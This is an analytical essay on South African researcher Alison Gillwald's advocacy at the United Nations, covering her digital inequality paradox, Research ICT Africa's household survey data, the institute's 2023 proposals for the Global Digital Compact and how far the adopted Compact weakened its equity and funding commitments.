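# Alison Gillwald on the Global Digital Compact and AI governance at the United Nations

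## Gillwald's background and the case brought to the UN

Alison Gillwald is a South African researcher on digital policy and the founding director of Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town. For most of the past decade she has argued at United Nations meetings that connecting more people to the internet does not by itself make a society more equal, and can make it less equal. This argument shaped what she and her colleagues wanted from the Global Digital Compact, the non-binding agreement on digital technology and AI that UN member states adopted in September 2024.

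### From regulator to UN adviser

Gillwald worked in regulation before she moved into research. In the first years after apartheid, she set up the policy department of South Africa's first independent broadcasting regulator. She joined the founding council of the South African Telecommunications Regulatory Authority in 1997, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Alison Gillwald*. A biography from Research ICT Africa says that President Nelson Mandela appointed her and that the council had to implement the law that opened the country's mobile market.

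She led the team at Research ICT Africa that helped the African Union Commission with its Data Policy Framework, a continental guide to how states should build and govern their data systems. She also sat on the Digital Inclusion Roundtable, a group under the UN Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation.

Gillwald no longer runs Research ICT Africa. The institute's *Pria Chetty assumes role of Executive Director from 1 July* (2025) announced the handover, after which Gillwald gave up all executive functions and stayed on as Distinguished Fellow. Tech Policy Press' *Alison Gillwald* gives her current title as Emeritus Distinguished Fellow, but the Forum's page and the University of Cape Town's *Prof Alison Gillwald* still call her executive director. Work the institute has published since July 2025 is therefore not evidence of Gillwald's own views unless she signed it.

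### How the UN came to discuss a Compact

The UN has convened the Internet Governance Forum every year since 2006. Governments, companies, civil society groups and engineers debate internet policy there but make no binding decisions. The 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa had 5,120 registered participants and more than 300 sessions, according to Digital Watch's *Internet Governance Forum 2022*.

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a digital compact in 2021 in *Our Common Agenda*, his reply to the declaration member states had adopted to mark the UN's 75th anniversary. After more than a year of consultations, he set out the idea at length in the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), a policy brief written for the Summit of the Future in 2024. The UN also called for written input, and Research ICT Africa responded in 2023 with a long submission by Gillwald and fourteen colleagues.

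The Compact is multilateral, which means governments settle the text among themselves and everyone else can at most submit papers and speak. The Forum is multistakeholder, so companies, civil society and technical experts take part in decisions too. Neither arrangement obviously favours Africa. Multilateral talks give every African state a seat but exclude its researchers and community groups. Multistakeholder meetings are open to anyone, but large companies can afford to keep attending and others may not be able to.

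Gillwald and her co-authors wrote that Africa had been "almost invisible" as these systems developed. They attributed much of the problem to limited capacity, since a global consensus on data protection, for example, means little in a country that cannot implement it. Digital Watch calls the choice between multilateral and multistakeholder approaches a false dichotomy. The Compact's history partly supports this view, since an open consultation contributed to the text, though governments then negotiated it and only they could adopt it.

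### The digital inequality paradox

Gillwald's main argument is that inequality can grow as more people come online, even though each new user means one fewer person is left out. Gillwald calls this the digital inequality paradox.

A country can reduce the number of people offline while the gap between its best-placed and worst-placed internet users grows. Where phones carry only calls and text messages, the gap that matters is between people who have a phone and people who don't, and each new phone narrows it. The internet is different because what people get out of it depends on their device, the price of data, the quality of the connection, their schooling and the languages they read. Someone with a laptop, a fast line and a degree can sell services abroad, while someone who occasionally buys a small data bundle for a cheap handset can check messages. Both count as internet users, though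 Gillwald and her colleagues call the second group "barely" online.

Gillwald and her co-authors also argue that people who do not bank, work or trade online leave little data with the platforms that collect it. Poor people, rural people and many women therefore hardly appear in the data used to build automated systems. When companies and governments use these systems to make decisions, the people missing from the data are most exposed to bad or discriminatory results. The co-authors accept that ethical design can reduce some of the bias, but deny that it can repair data produced by an unequal society.

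This case predates the Compact by several years. *World summit on the information society 2017* (2017), Research ICT Africa's statement to a UN forum that June, already claims that growing access amplifies inequality. Gillwald used the title *From digital divide to digital inequality* for both a keynote in Cape Town in July 2017 and a paper in Antwerp that September. The Antwerp paper, subtitled *The connectivity paradox*, opens with Gillwald's complaint that the Broadband Commission, a UN body that promotes broadband for development, engages little with development behind the rhetoric. The paradox had its present name by April 2019, when Gillwald (2019), in *WSIS 2019*, told another UN forum that it was arguably the biggest policy challenge facing developing countries.

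Stated without qualification, the claim is too strong. There is no gap in access when nobody is online or when everybody is. In between, inequality of access rises and then falls, peaking when roughly half the population is connected. In a country where a fifth of adults are online, growth can therefore widen the gaps as a matter of arithmetic, which tells us little about what happens later. The submission accepts part of this. It predicts that women's internet access will move towards the parity already seen in mobile voice services, though it considers this a long way off in most developing countries. The paradox therefore depends on whether gaps in *use* grow while gaps in access close.

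### What the household surveys found

Gillwald told the 2019 forum that mobile operators' counts of active SIM cards are misleading in prepaid markets because they do not show how many different people hold the cards, whether they are men or women, or what they earn. The counts also leave out everyone who is not connected. Research ICT Africa has run household surveys since 2004 to collect this missing information. The recent rounds are called After Access.

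The slides for AfriSIG's *After Access 2022-2023* (2024), a session at a school on internet governance, describe the latest survey round. Interviewers visited at least 1,000 households in each of seven countries and questioned one randomly chosen person over fifteen per household. The Nigerian sample was larger, at 2,230 households, according to Media Rights Agenda's *A Staggering Two-Thirds of Nigerians are not Online, Says Research ICT Africa*.

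The table gives results for the three countries compared in the 2023 submission. The gender gap is the amount by which men's access rate exceeds women's, as a percentage of the women's rate.

| Country | Online, 2018 | Online, 2022 | Gender gap, 2012 | Gender gap, 2018 | Gender gap, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 53% | 70% | 36% | 16% | 2% |
| Nigeria | under 30% | about 33% | 48% | 59% | 54% |
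| Uganda | 14% or 8% | 18% or 22% | 116% | 29% | 57% |

The South African figures come from Research ICT Africa's *Intersectional inequality inhibits digital substitution aimed at mitigating COVID-19 effects* and *Digital Africa post the Pandemic*. The institute published two sets of figures for Uganda. *Internet usage trends in Uganda*, a 2023 brief, puts access at 18%, up four percentage points since 2018, while *Digital Africa post the pandemic* (2025) reports a rise from 8% to 22%.

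The submission reports that access in Nigeria fell between 2018 and 2022, but also that household access rose significantly in all three countries. Both can be true if a household counts as connected once any member is. Suppose there are 100 homes with two adults each, and both adults are online in 30 of them. Then 30% of homes and 30% of adults have access. If 40 homes later have at least one user but only 50 of the 200 adults are online, household access has risen to 40% and individual access has fallen to 25%. The submission does not say whether something similar happened in Nigeria.

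I̶t is at least as likely that the fall never took place.

In 2019 Gillwald said the 2018 survey had found more than 70% of Nigerians offline. Media Rights Agenda puts the share at two-thirds for 2022, which implies a small rise in access. Separate Gallup polling found that access rose from 31% to 45% among Nigerian men between 2019 and 2021, and from 20% to 27% among women. The institute may have revised its 2018 estimates, as it seems to have done for Uganda. Either way, the Nigerian decline is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

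South Africa does not fit the simple version of the paradox, since access grew by 17 points and the gender gap nearly closed. But the national averages hide large differences. In the institute's 2021 phone survey, 48% of rural African women were online, compared with 90% of urban white men. Among South Africans online in 2022, men were ahead of women in nine of the twelve kinds of use interviewers asked about.

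Uganda fits the paradox better, because its gender gap widened as access grew, but the numbers are small. On the later figures, and assuming equal numbers of men and women, about 7% of women and 9% of men were online in 2018, compared with 17% and 27% in 2022. The two-point difference in 2018 could easily be sampling error, and the gap has halved since 2012. Nigeria's gap narrowed slightly, but this does not test the paradox either way because it is unclear whether access rose or fell.

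Across the seven countries, the gaps tend to be widest where the fewest people are online, which is consistent with gaps eventually closing as access spreads. The data on use support Gillwald's argument better. In the 2022 round, some 97% of internet users were on social networks, and fewer than a fifth did any work online. A later interview study by the institute, described in the ITU's *Beyond the Access Gap*, gives some of the reasons: women ration data because of its cost, and some husbands control the phone. This is strong evidence that many connected people are barely online, but it does not show that the gap between users has grown because more people connected. Showing that would take comparable measures of use over several rounds. The surveys also did not measure who appears in the data behind AI systems, so that part of the argument rests on reasoning.

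The older gap in access remains. Women in low- and middle-income countries are 12% less likely than men to use mobile internet, according to industry figures in ITWeb (2026).

### The 2022 Forum session

Gillwald made the argument at the Internet Governance Forum in Addis Ababa on 28 November 2022, in a high-level session on digital rights. Research ICT Africa's *RIA at UN IGF 2022* (2022) lists the session's subject as applying human rights online and protecting data, one of the Compact's proposed action areas. The panel included ministers, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, Google's Vint Cerf and a human rights lead from Meta. Each panelist had about 90 seconds per answer. The captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2022 Day 0 High-Level Leaders Session II* (2022) have gaps where the sound failed.

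Several speakers thought the necessary rights already existed. Cerf wanted to start from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Irene Khan, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, said the problem was implementation. Gillwald thought this view was too narrow. She said regulators had concentrated on individual privacy and free expression, and the pandemic had shown the need to govern data for collective interests as well. When asked about algorithms, she objected that policymakers expect people to enjoy rights online that they do not have offline. She said transparency and ethical design would not address the exclusion of people who are underrepresented in automated systems.

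Gillwald and Viktors Makarovs, Latvia's envoy on digital affairs, disagreed most sharply over "digital colonialism". Makarovs did not find the idea very useful. He argued that big technology companies will exploit anyone the law lets them exploit, in Europe as much as elsewhere, so the remedy is to regulate. Gillwald accepted the term as a description of how companies take valuable data from communities. But she argued that the legal changes that ended colonial rule left its economic inequalities in place, and that new data laws could do the same. On that view, African states could copy Europe's privacy rules and still see most of the value of their data go elsewhere.

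She therefore asked for the rules on who gets access to data to reflect social and economic rights and rights that communities hold collectively, as well as "first generation" rights, the civil and political freedoms that protect individuals. To achieve this, Gillwald said in her closing statement, resources that many people can use at once, such as the internet, radio spectrum and data, should be treated as "global digital public goods". Their governance should be coordinated globally so that benefits and harms fall more evenly within each country. She and her colleagues built their submission around that idea a few months later.

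## The proposals of 2023

In their nearly forty-page submission, *What would a Just Global Digital Compact for Africa look like?*, Gillwald and her colleagues developed her idea of global digital public goods into proposals for global rules. They also asked for the money and skills African states would need to apply those rules.

### How the institute wrote it

The text began as a discussion paper, which the institute opened for comment on 3 April 2023. The notice, Research ICT Africa's *What will a just global digital compact look like for Africa?*, announced a public webinar for 6 April and a final version for 15 April. People could comment by email or online form, and there was a French translation. Research ICT Africa lists the submission under 6 June 2023. Digital Watch later reposted the text under the heading "May 2024", which is misleading because the institute wrote it in 2023.

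Rwanda and Sweden, which led the intergovernmental talks, had asked for input on seven themes. Research ICT Africa's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* addresses six of them and adds another, public statistics. The co-authors name the institute's donors, which included Sweden's aid agency, and say the views are not the donors' own.

Gillwald's name comes first of fifteen, but the list is roughly alphabetical by first name, so its order is little evidence of who wrote what. Her other work is better evidence. The arguments about public goods and capacity appear in a conference paper she co-wrote in 2019 and in an essay she published alone in 2024. She also argued for public goods in her notes for a June 2023 panel, which the United Nations (2023) published. The funding scheme and the AI recommendations appear in neither the notes nor the essay, so it is safer to credit them to the group.

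### Why spectrum, the internet and data count as public goods

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and there is no natural way to keep anyone out. Free-to-air radio is an example, because an extra listener takes nothing from the others and the station cannot stop anyone with a receiver from tuning in. Encrypted television does not meet the second condition, because the broadcaster can exclude viewers. Research ICT Africa calls a public good "impure" when someone has made it excludable, often through regulation or for profit.

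None of the three resources fits the definition neatly. Two transmitters using the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so a broadcast is closer to a public good than the spectrum that carries it. Internet providers can cut off people who don't pay, and a crowded network slows down. Data comes closest, because copying a dataset leaves the original intact. But Gillwald (2024) goes too far when she also describes data as naturally non-excludable, because a company can shut everyone else out by keeping its data on its own servers, without any help from the law.

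The better argument is about spillovers. When a school gets a good connection, employers and neighbours who pay nothing for it also benefit. The price reflects only what the school can afford, so a market will supply too few such connections. This is a reason for public rules even where a resource fails the economists' tests. The co-authors add that public investment helped develop many of the technologies that companies now sell as private goods.

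### What demand-side valuation would change

Governments usually value spectrum by what operators will pay for it, often at auction. Gillwald and her colleagues call this supply-side valuation. They want governments to weigh it against demand-side valuation, which counts the social and economic benefit of using spectrum.

Suppose an operator holds a nationwide licence that covers a poor rural district. Running a mast there would cost $50,000 a year and bring in $30,000 from subscribers, so the operator doesn't build one and the frequencies go unused. A community network with cheaper equipment could serve the district for $20,000 a year and provide benefits worth $60,000 a year to the residents, the school and the clinic, but it could never have outbid the operator for a national licence. A regulator that looks only at auction revenue would leave the frequencies unused. If it also counted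 the benefit to users, it would open them to unlicensed use, as governments already do for Wi-Fi, and the district would gain $40,000 a year at no cost to the operator.

Research ICT Africa suggests several ways to do this, including tax rebates for operators that share spectrum, simple licences for small networks, and frequencies reserved for free access at schools. The annex goes further and recommends taking unused spectrum away from operators.

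The choice is harder in a city, where many users on the same frequencies would interfere with one another and an exclusive licence may serve people better. The co-authors ask for a balance between the two valuations but give no method for measuring social benefit, so they offer little help to a regulator who has to settle a real conflict.

Idle rural spectrum is also only a small part of Africa's access problem. By the submission's figures, mobile broadband covers more than 75% of people in most African countries and well over 90% in many. Most people who are offline therefore already live within reach of a signal, so shared spectrum would help them mainly by making data cheaper. Lower prices could matter a good deal, since 70% of South Africans and 61% of Ugandans in the 2022 survey named data prices as the main obstacle. But many people cannot afford a smartphone or lack the schooling to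 make much use of one, and spectrum policy addresses neither problem.

The co-authors apply the same reasoning to data. They would require companies to release data useful for public planning, even if only six months after using it commercially. They suggest that operators could contribute data in place of some of their payments to universal service funds, which are meant to extend networks into unprofitable areas but have mostly failed to do so. A transport ministry could then plan bus routes from old records of phone movements. But such records can identify people even after a company removes the names, and a six-month delay protects the company's business more than its customers' privacy.

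### Global platforms and the question of who pays

An African government can impose conditions on a mobile operator because the operator has masts, staff and a licence in the country, but a social network can serve the same population without opening an office there. Research ICT Africa argues that states acting alone cannot enforce taxes on such companies, and the same difficulty arises with labour and data protection rules.

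The co-authors say profit-shifting by digital platforms costs developing countries over $500 billion a year. This looks much too high, since economists have estimated about that much for all multinationals worldwide. The problem is real, though, and Uganda, Tanzania, Zambia and Cameroon responded by taxing the people they could reach, with levies on the use of social media and messaging apps. The co-authors say Uganda's levy reduced both internet use and tax revenue. They want governments to abolish levies on users and cooperate to tax the platforms instead. They also want rules for sharing the proceeds, because weaker countries could lose out if states make separate deals.

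Countries fund public goods such as schools through taxes, but there is no global equivalent. The co-authors think development aid has produced uneven results and propose supplementing it with digital taxes and "solidarity mechanisms". The only scheme they work out in detail is a digital solidarity fund, which would receive 1% of the fees people pay to register internet domain names. States would apply to the fund for money to collect digital statistics. The fund is modelled on Brazil, where the national domain registry spends part of its fees on household surveys.

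There were roughly 350 million registered domain names in 2023. At about $10 a year each, 1% would raise some $35 million, enough for a serious survey programme but very little compared with the cost of networks and devices. The co-authors do not say who would collect the money from the many separate registries. Funding access would cost much more and would depend on digital taxes, but they do not say how these taxes would work or estimate how much they would raise.

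### Is a seat at the table enough?

The phrase "almost invisible" and the argument that global agreements mean little where states cannot implement them both date from the 2019 conference paper *The Governance of Global Digital Public Goods*. In it, Gillwald and van der Spuy also argue that other regions have an interest in Africa acquiring the capacity to implement such agreements. For example, if one country has no police unit able to investigate online fraud, criminals can operate from there against victims anywhere.

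Africa's recent experience gives the capacity argument some support. The African Union now has a Data Policy Framework and a continental AI strategy, but they are hard to implement and enforce, according to Research ICT Africa's *Governance beyond ethics* (2026).

But the capacity a state needs depends on what the rules require, which is decided by the states that negotiate them. If African governments wait until they can enforce global rules before pressing for influence, they may spend years learning to enforce rules that suit other countries. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) argue in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that international AI governance already reflects the assumptions of richer countries. Gillwald and van der Spuy's own work supports this objection. They warn that foreign funders sometimes use support for internet governance to "launder"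 their own policies into the laws of developing countries, so capacity-building can itself lead to dependence.

The submission does not really answer this because it treats the capacity to negotiate rules and the capacity to enforce them as one. Negotiating takes a small team of specialists and allies who will vote together, while enforcement takes functioning institutions across a whole country. A poor state can develop the capacity to negotiate long before it can enforce rules, and African states voting as a bloc can change a UN text even if their regulators at home are weak. Some rules would also help Africans without any African enforcement. If the United States made its technology companies meet a safety standard worldwide, users in Kampala would benefit whether or not Uganda had a regulator.

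So states need capacity to benefit fully from an agreement, but they can influence one without it. The co-authors would probably accept this, since they also want Africa to help set the global agenda. Gillwald is more pessimistic in her 2024 essay. She doubts that consensus-building among states, companies and civil society can redress digital inequality, given the resources large technology companies have for lobbying. If she is right, African states could join the negotiations with capable institutions and still not get an agreement that redresses it.

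The recommendations do less about capacity than one would expect from the argument. The co-authors call for training regulators, strengthening national statistics offices and improving AI skills, but do not estimate what any of this would cost. The annex, the part a busy negotiator was most likely to read, omits the recommendation on training telecommunications regulators.

### Four rights over data

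Data justice, as Research ICT Africa uses the term, means that data should not deepen existing inequalities and that the people it comes from should share in its value. The co-authors turn this into four economic rights, which they took from Singh and Gurumurthy (2022), in *A Primer on Data and Economic Justice*. Parminder Jeet Singh and Anita Gurumurthy work at IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy group, and wrote the primer for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. Gillwald co-led the project and wrote a companion primer on social justice with Kelle Howson. The four rights belong to communities as well as individuals:

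- The right to benefit from one's data and avoid economic harm. People normally earn money by working or creating something, and most people do neither when they generate data. Singh and Gurumurthy reply that communities can hold rights to royalties from minerals they did not make, and that data has an even closer tie to the community, since it would not exist without it.
- The right to access one's data and pass it to others. One driver's trip records are worth little, but a thousand drivers could move theirs from a ride-hailing platform to a cooperative and compete with it.
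- The right to appropriate representation in data, which includes the right to stay out of it. A welfare agency should not overlook poor households because they left no digital trail, but people should also be able to refuse collection.
- The right to take part in governing data and the economic systems that run on it.

Singh and Gurumurthy admit that the theory needs more work where several parties have rival claims to the same data. A record of a taxi ride concerns the driver, the passenger, the platform and arguably the city. It is also unclear who speaks for a community, or what happens when some of its members want to sell the data and others want to withhold it.

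The rights are also hard to reconcile with the idea of data as a public good. Large technology companies can use open data too, and they have the most computing power and staff to profit from it. The co-authors concede that open data benefits powerful private interests most unless policy prevents this. But a community has to be able to keep others out if it wants to control its data and earn something from it. Data trusts, which manage data on behalf of a group, could offer a compromise by giving researchers and local firms free access and charging everyone else. The submission supports such arrangements without acknowledging that they give up much of the openness its public goods argument relies on.

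### From AI ethics to economic regulation

Most rules on data and AI aim to prevent harm, for example by protecting privacy or requiring companies to explain automated decisions. Gillwald and her colleagues call this negative regulation and consider it necessary but insufficient. A lending algorithm could be transparent and still leave the data and the profits with a foreign company. They also want positive regulation, which changes who can compete and who benefits, through competition law, public procurement, access to data and rules that let rival services work together. IT for Change's *Reframing AI governance through a political economy lens* (2023) makes a similar case. Gillwald developed the idea in a 2024 policy brief on regulating data and AI for economic benefit, written with researchers from Brazil and India (Gillwald, Rodrigues and colleagues).

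The submission's chapter on AI starts from the fact that foreign companies dominate the African market with systems trained mainly on foreign data. Only a few African countries, including Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda, had a national AI strategy or were considering one. Africans also do much of the low-paid work behind AI, such as cleaning datasets and moderating content, with little bargaining power. The co-authors proposed banning some uses outright, such as using biometric data to predict who will commit crimes.

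Research ICT Africa makes seven recommendations on AI. Six concern infrastructure, skills, gender equality, African values in AI ethics, development aid and cooperation between countries. These six are sensible, but few governments would object to them, and they contain little of the economic regulation the co-authors say is missing elsewhere.

The last proposal is more demanding. It would make the "handful of corporations" driving rapid AI development answer to public authorities for current and future risks. The co-authors do not say which authorities. By their own reasoning, an African regulator could not compel a company with no local presence, so the authority would have to be an international body or the governments of the countries where the companies are based. Without naming one, the proposal is hard to assess and would have been easy for negotiators to ignore.

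### The papers for the AI Advisory Body

Later in 2023 the UN invited papers of about 2,000 words for its new AI Advisory Body, according to eTrade for all's *Call for Papers on Global AI Governance*. Research ICT Africa sent four, and its website lists them all under 3 October 2023. The institute names no author for any of them.

Research ICT Africa's *Submission on AI, elections and good democratic governance in Africa* proposes merging existing UN entities into a secretariat for AI, and suggests looking for candidates among the teams in a 2021 UN working group. The institute expects this to benefit African democracy, but its published summary does not explain how a UN office would affect, say, a disinformation campaign in Nigeria. There is no good reason to credit this paper to Gillwald. The institute's main report on the subject, *Decoding the Ballot* (2023), is by Timcke and Hlomani.

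Research ICT Africa's *Submission on AI security risk in Africa and global governance* argues that AI-powered cyberattacks and data breaches do the most damage to those least prepared for them. The institute's *Submission on global governance of artificial intelligence* describes a cycle in which AI systems learn from unequal societies and then make them more unequal.

The remaining paper, Research ICT Africa's *What might a just AI global governance framework look like for Africa?*, is the closest to Gillwald's own work and draws openly on the Compact submission. It supports common rules for safe and transparent AI but warns that the new focus could divert "resources and attention" from the unfinished work of providing universal access. Without that work, it argues, much of the world will also lack the basic public data needed to judge whether any policy is succeeding.

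Gillwald had already made this complaint under her own name in panel notes from June 2023. She wrote that donors, researchers and policymakers had turned away from affordable access and toward big data and machine learning, and that this was making digital inequality worse. In 2024 she repeated the point and added that the shift had taken resources from measuring inequality. The institute has a stake in this because it relies on donors and runs the kind of surveys she wants funded.

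The warning is plausible, but neither Gillwald nor the institute gives spending figures to prove it. The best evidence would be donor budgets in which money for connectivity fell as money for AI rose. Even then, some AI funding might pay for basic access, because donors to AI projects might also build infrastructure, as the Compact submission recommends. The Broadband Commission ended in 2025 without meeting its target of getting everyone online, and fell furthest short in Africa, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Commission for Global AI Governance*. Its successor deals with AI, so official attention has clearly moved. But the Broadband Commission worked for fifteen years, and AI dominated policy debate only in the last few, so AI can explain at most part of the shortfall.

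## From consultation to Gillwald's verdict on the Compact, 2023 to 2024

Governments negotiated the Compact during 2024. Gillwald had argued her case publicly before they had a draft, and gave her verdict within days of their agreeing on a final text.

### Kyoto, October 2023

IT for Change and its allies held a session on the Compact at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto on 8 October 2023. They asked speakers to "build", "break" or "fix" the idea, and put Gillwald among the builders. The captions in the Forum's *IGF 2023 Day 0 Event 79 A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023) are the best record of her speech. They show Gillwald setting out the digital inequality paradox, although the organisers' summary, which the Forum published under much the same title, credits it to Shamika Sirimanne, a UN trade official.

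Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, spoke first. He said connecting the 2.6 to 2.7 billion people still offline would not be enough, since the world was behind on 85% of its development goals for 2030. Gillwald agreed that connection was not enough but did not accept the 85% figure. For Africa, she said, "we simply don't know", because published statistics on matters such as gender inequality are extrapolated from a few data points across the continent. She wanted the Compact to cover public statistics, which she considered more fundamental than data in general.

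She also complained that officials had taken over the term "digital public goods", which she uses to justify public regulation. In her account, the Secretary-General's office had narrowed its meaning to a public-private scheme for opening up data.

The negotiators later defined digital public goods in a way close to the meaning she disliked. Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*, collected responses from seven people, including Gillwald and Rebecca MacKinnon of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. MacKinnon quotes the Compact's list of these goods: "open-source software, open data, open AI models, open standards and open content". She welcomed the definition, which fits an open encyclopedia. But because it leaves out idle radio spectrum, it doesn't help a community network that wants to use that spectrum.

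Gillwald's other main point in Kyoto was that Research ICT Africa's surveys show the obstacles to getting online are "now not infrastructural". Education, and the income that goes with it, largely determines who gets online, so a communications ministry cannot solve the problem alone. She added that policymakers had "abdicated" some of their responsibility for economic regulation because they assumed nobody can regulate global technology companies.

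Two other contributors anticipated the next year's difficulties. Renata Avila of the Open Knowledge Foundation asked how governments that spend much of their budgets on debt would pay for any of this. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a retired professor who has followed these talks for decades, asked how outside groups could be sure their input would count once governments were negotiating. Gill replied that such groups could meet the diplomats leading the talks between sessions and lobby their own governments, which offered people like Gillwald a hearing but no say in the final wording.

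### São Paulo and the African consultation

By April 2024 the negotiators had a first full text, known as the zero draft. At the end of that month governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups met in São Paulo for NETmundial+10, a conference on how people outside government should take part in digital policy. Research ICT Africa announced that Gillwald was participating and would also join a G20 event on information integrity held alongside the conference. The announcement does not show what she said there.

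According to NETmundial+10's *Final Report* (2024), the conference's collective conclusions drew on 154 written contributions submitted beforehand and input from 422 participants, in person or online. The participants reaffirmed ten principles for internet governance that an earlier meeting had adopted in 2014, and added guidelines for applying them. The statement from NETmundial+10 (2024) is non-binding, but it had some effect, because governments reaffirmed the NETmundial principles in their June draft of the Compact. These principles are mostly about who takes part in decisions, whereas Gillwald was mainly concerned with who benefits from those decisions.

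On 7 May the institute and the UN's Economic Commission for Africa (ECA) held an online consultation on the zero draft. More than 100 people registered. Liz Orembo presented the institute's position, according to ECA (2024). That account does not mention Gillwald, so the recommendations are attributable to the participants.

They asked for new ways to fund affordable connections, including community networks, and for data broken down by sex and age. They also wanted the Internet Governance Forum to follow up on the Compact in a dedicated track. The next day an ECA official presented their main points at a workshop with the diplomats leading the negotiations.

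All three requests have close counterparts in the June draft. Governments promised to invest in infrastructure "including satellites and community networks", to collect more detailed data, and to invite the Forum to set up a yearly discussion track. The consultation may have helped, but many other groups wanted the same things, and the draft does not show whose requests were decisive.

### The response to the AI Advisory Body

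The AI Advisory Body published an interim version of *Governing AI for Humanity* in December 2023, and Research ICT Africa responded in April 2024. The response was mostly favourable, according to the institute's summary, *RIA provides feedback on the UN's interim report on AI governance*. The institute agreed that AI's benefits go largely to "a handful of states, companies, and individuals" and supported the proposal that UN member states adopt shared norms.

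The institute criticised the Advisory Body for describing an unequal distribution without going far enough into its causes. It wanted more on the drivers of inequality and exploitation, and on redress and redistribution. Donors can pay for computing power that poor countries lack, but if the shortage exists because a few companies control the market, someone also has to change the rules of that market. The institute names no author for the response, so it shows the position of the organisation Gillwald then led and not necessarily her own.

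### Gillwald's verdict

TechCentral, a South African news site, published an early reaction from Gillwald on 30 September 2024. She said a "messy process of consensus" had produced significant compromises, but called the result a "peg in the ground" from which governments could make further progress.

Her fuller statement appeared on 8 October in the collection by Hendrix. She sees "a significant erosion of principles of equity, redress" and of commitments to international solidarity funding for anything beyond AI. But given how divided governments are, she thinks it is "perhaps a triumph" that they agreed on anything at all.

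Gillwald also accuses both the Compact's negotiators and the AI Advisory Body of "tech solutionism", treating deep-rooted human problems as if technology could fix them. In her view, neither group's document acknowledges the structural inequalities that digitalisation is making worse. She repeats that frameworks for ethical AI cannot make up for the people missing from the data. Unless governments recognise the paradox, she writes, the Compact will not solve the problem that led Guterres to call for it.

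Even so, she calls the Compact "our only hope" of mobilising the cooperation needed to reduce digital inequality. She says much will depend on how governments and UN officials use its implementation and monitoring mechanisms, and on whether they are willing to "disrupt dominant interests".

### What happened to the money

Gillwald told TechCentral that negotiators had removed a solidarity fund for infrastructure and another for digital inequality, while keeping one for AI. The second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, contains neither of the first two funds, so if they were ever in the text, negotiators had removed them by then. For connectivity, governments promised only "innovative and blended financing mechanisms", which combine public money with private investment. They also invited companies and philanthropists to make pledges.

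Guterres had proposed a stronger measure, a Digital Development Tax that would make global platform companies help pay for connecting people. IT for Change discusses the tax in a critique of the fourth revision, published in Bot Populi shortly before governments adopted the Compact. The tax was close to the digital taxes in Gillwald's 2023 submission, and it does not appear in the June draft either.

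The proposal for an AI fund was weakened more than Gillwald's comments suggest. In June governments asked the Secretary-General "to establish a Global Fund for AI for Sustainable Development". In the fourth revision, IT for Change found only financing options involving the private sector and philanthropy. The adopted Compact asks the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, taking into account the AI Advisory Body's recommendation of a fund. South Africa and its allies had therefore kept a request for financing proposals in the text, but not the fund itself.

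The provisions on AI skills and resources changed less. The June draft encourages partnerships to train people, widen access to open models and computing power, and "facilitate AI model training and development". IT for Change complains that the fourth revision would limit developing countries to importing foreign models and adapting them with local data. That is hard to reconcile with the June wording, which includes building models. The problem is that governments encouraged these measures without committing money to them.

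It is also unclear how much an infrastructure fund would have helped with the problem Gillwald described in Kyoto. If education and income now matter more than coverage, most of the benefit would have come from the digital inequality fund she also mentioned, and only if that fund paid for things like schooling and devices. She comes close to saying this in the TechCentral interview, where she calls access meaningless without education.

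### How much equity the text lost

The June draft states the principle closest to Gillwald's concerns, that people cannot be meaningfully included in the digital economy unless governments tackle "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". It adds that digital cooperation should not worsen existing inequalities. The adopted Compact keeps both points. Governments also kept the word "equitable" in their objective on data governance and added "responsible" before it.

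They weakened the targets instead. In June they aimed for basic broadband to cost less than 2% of the average income of the poorest 40% of each country's population. This was demanding, because the Broadband Commission's existing target was 2% of average income across the whole population, and more than half of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa had not met even that by 2023, according to Bot Populi.

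In a country where people earn $150 a month on average but the poorest 40% average $50, the Commission's target would allow a price of $3 a month, while the June draft would allow no more than $1. The adopted Compact gives no figure and aims only to make basic broadband affordable to as many people as possible.

The final text also replaced the June draft's digital skills targets, 80% of people with basic skills and 60% with intermediate or advanced skills, with a general aim. On public statistics, governments kept a target of 50% more data for monitoring the development goals, broken down by income, sex, location and other characteristics, but replaced a matching target of 50% more funding with a promise of an unspecified increase. In Kyoto, Gillwald had asked for better statistics, so this is a partial success that she leaves out of her verdict.

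These changes support her claim that equity eroded, although they weakened the commitments more than the principles she names. A government can endorse fairness without committing to anything measurable, such as a price target, that researchers could show it had missed.

Her complaint about redress is harder to confirm. In the June draft, redress and remedy mean help for people whose rights have been violated online. Gillwald and her institute use "redress" more broadly, to include correcting an unfair distribution of wealth and opportunity. The June draft did not include redress in that sense, so she must be comparing the Compact with an earlier text or with what she had hoped for.

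Gillwald told TechCentral that the parts on climate change had not made it into the final Compact. This is only partly right, because governments dropped an aim of net-zero emissions from digital infrastructure by 2050 but kept more general language on sustainability.

### Do the two documents ignore structural inequality?

Gillwald's charge is wrong if taken literally. Besides the principle on market power, the June draft refers to "asymmetric concentrations of data" and to "structural and systematic barriers" that keep women offline. It also links gaps in data to biased results, a central step in her own argument. The negotiators treated access as only part of the problem and wrote about affordability, skills and "meaningful" connectivity throughout.

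IT for Change makes a more careful version of the same criticism in Bot Populi. It accepts that the negotiators named concentrated power as a problem, but objects that they made no commitments equal to it. The June draft supports this criticism. In the section on the digital economy, governments promise a fair environment in which small firms can compete, support for start-ups, and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", but they do not promise to enforce competition law against dominant platforms or to tax them.

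The AI Advisory Body's final report, which came out in the same month as the Compact, also deals with inequality between countries. The body counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that had joined none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. It recommended a global fund to widen access to computing power, data and skills.

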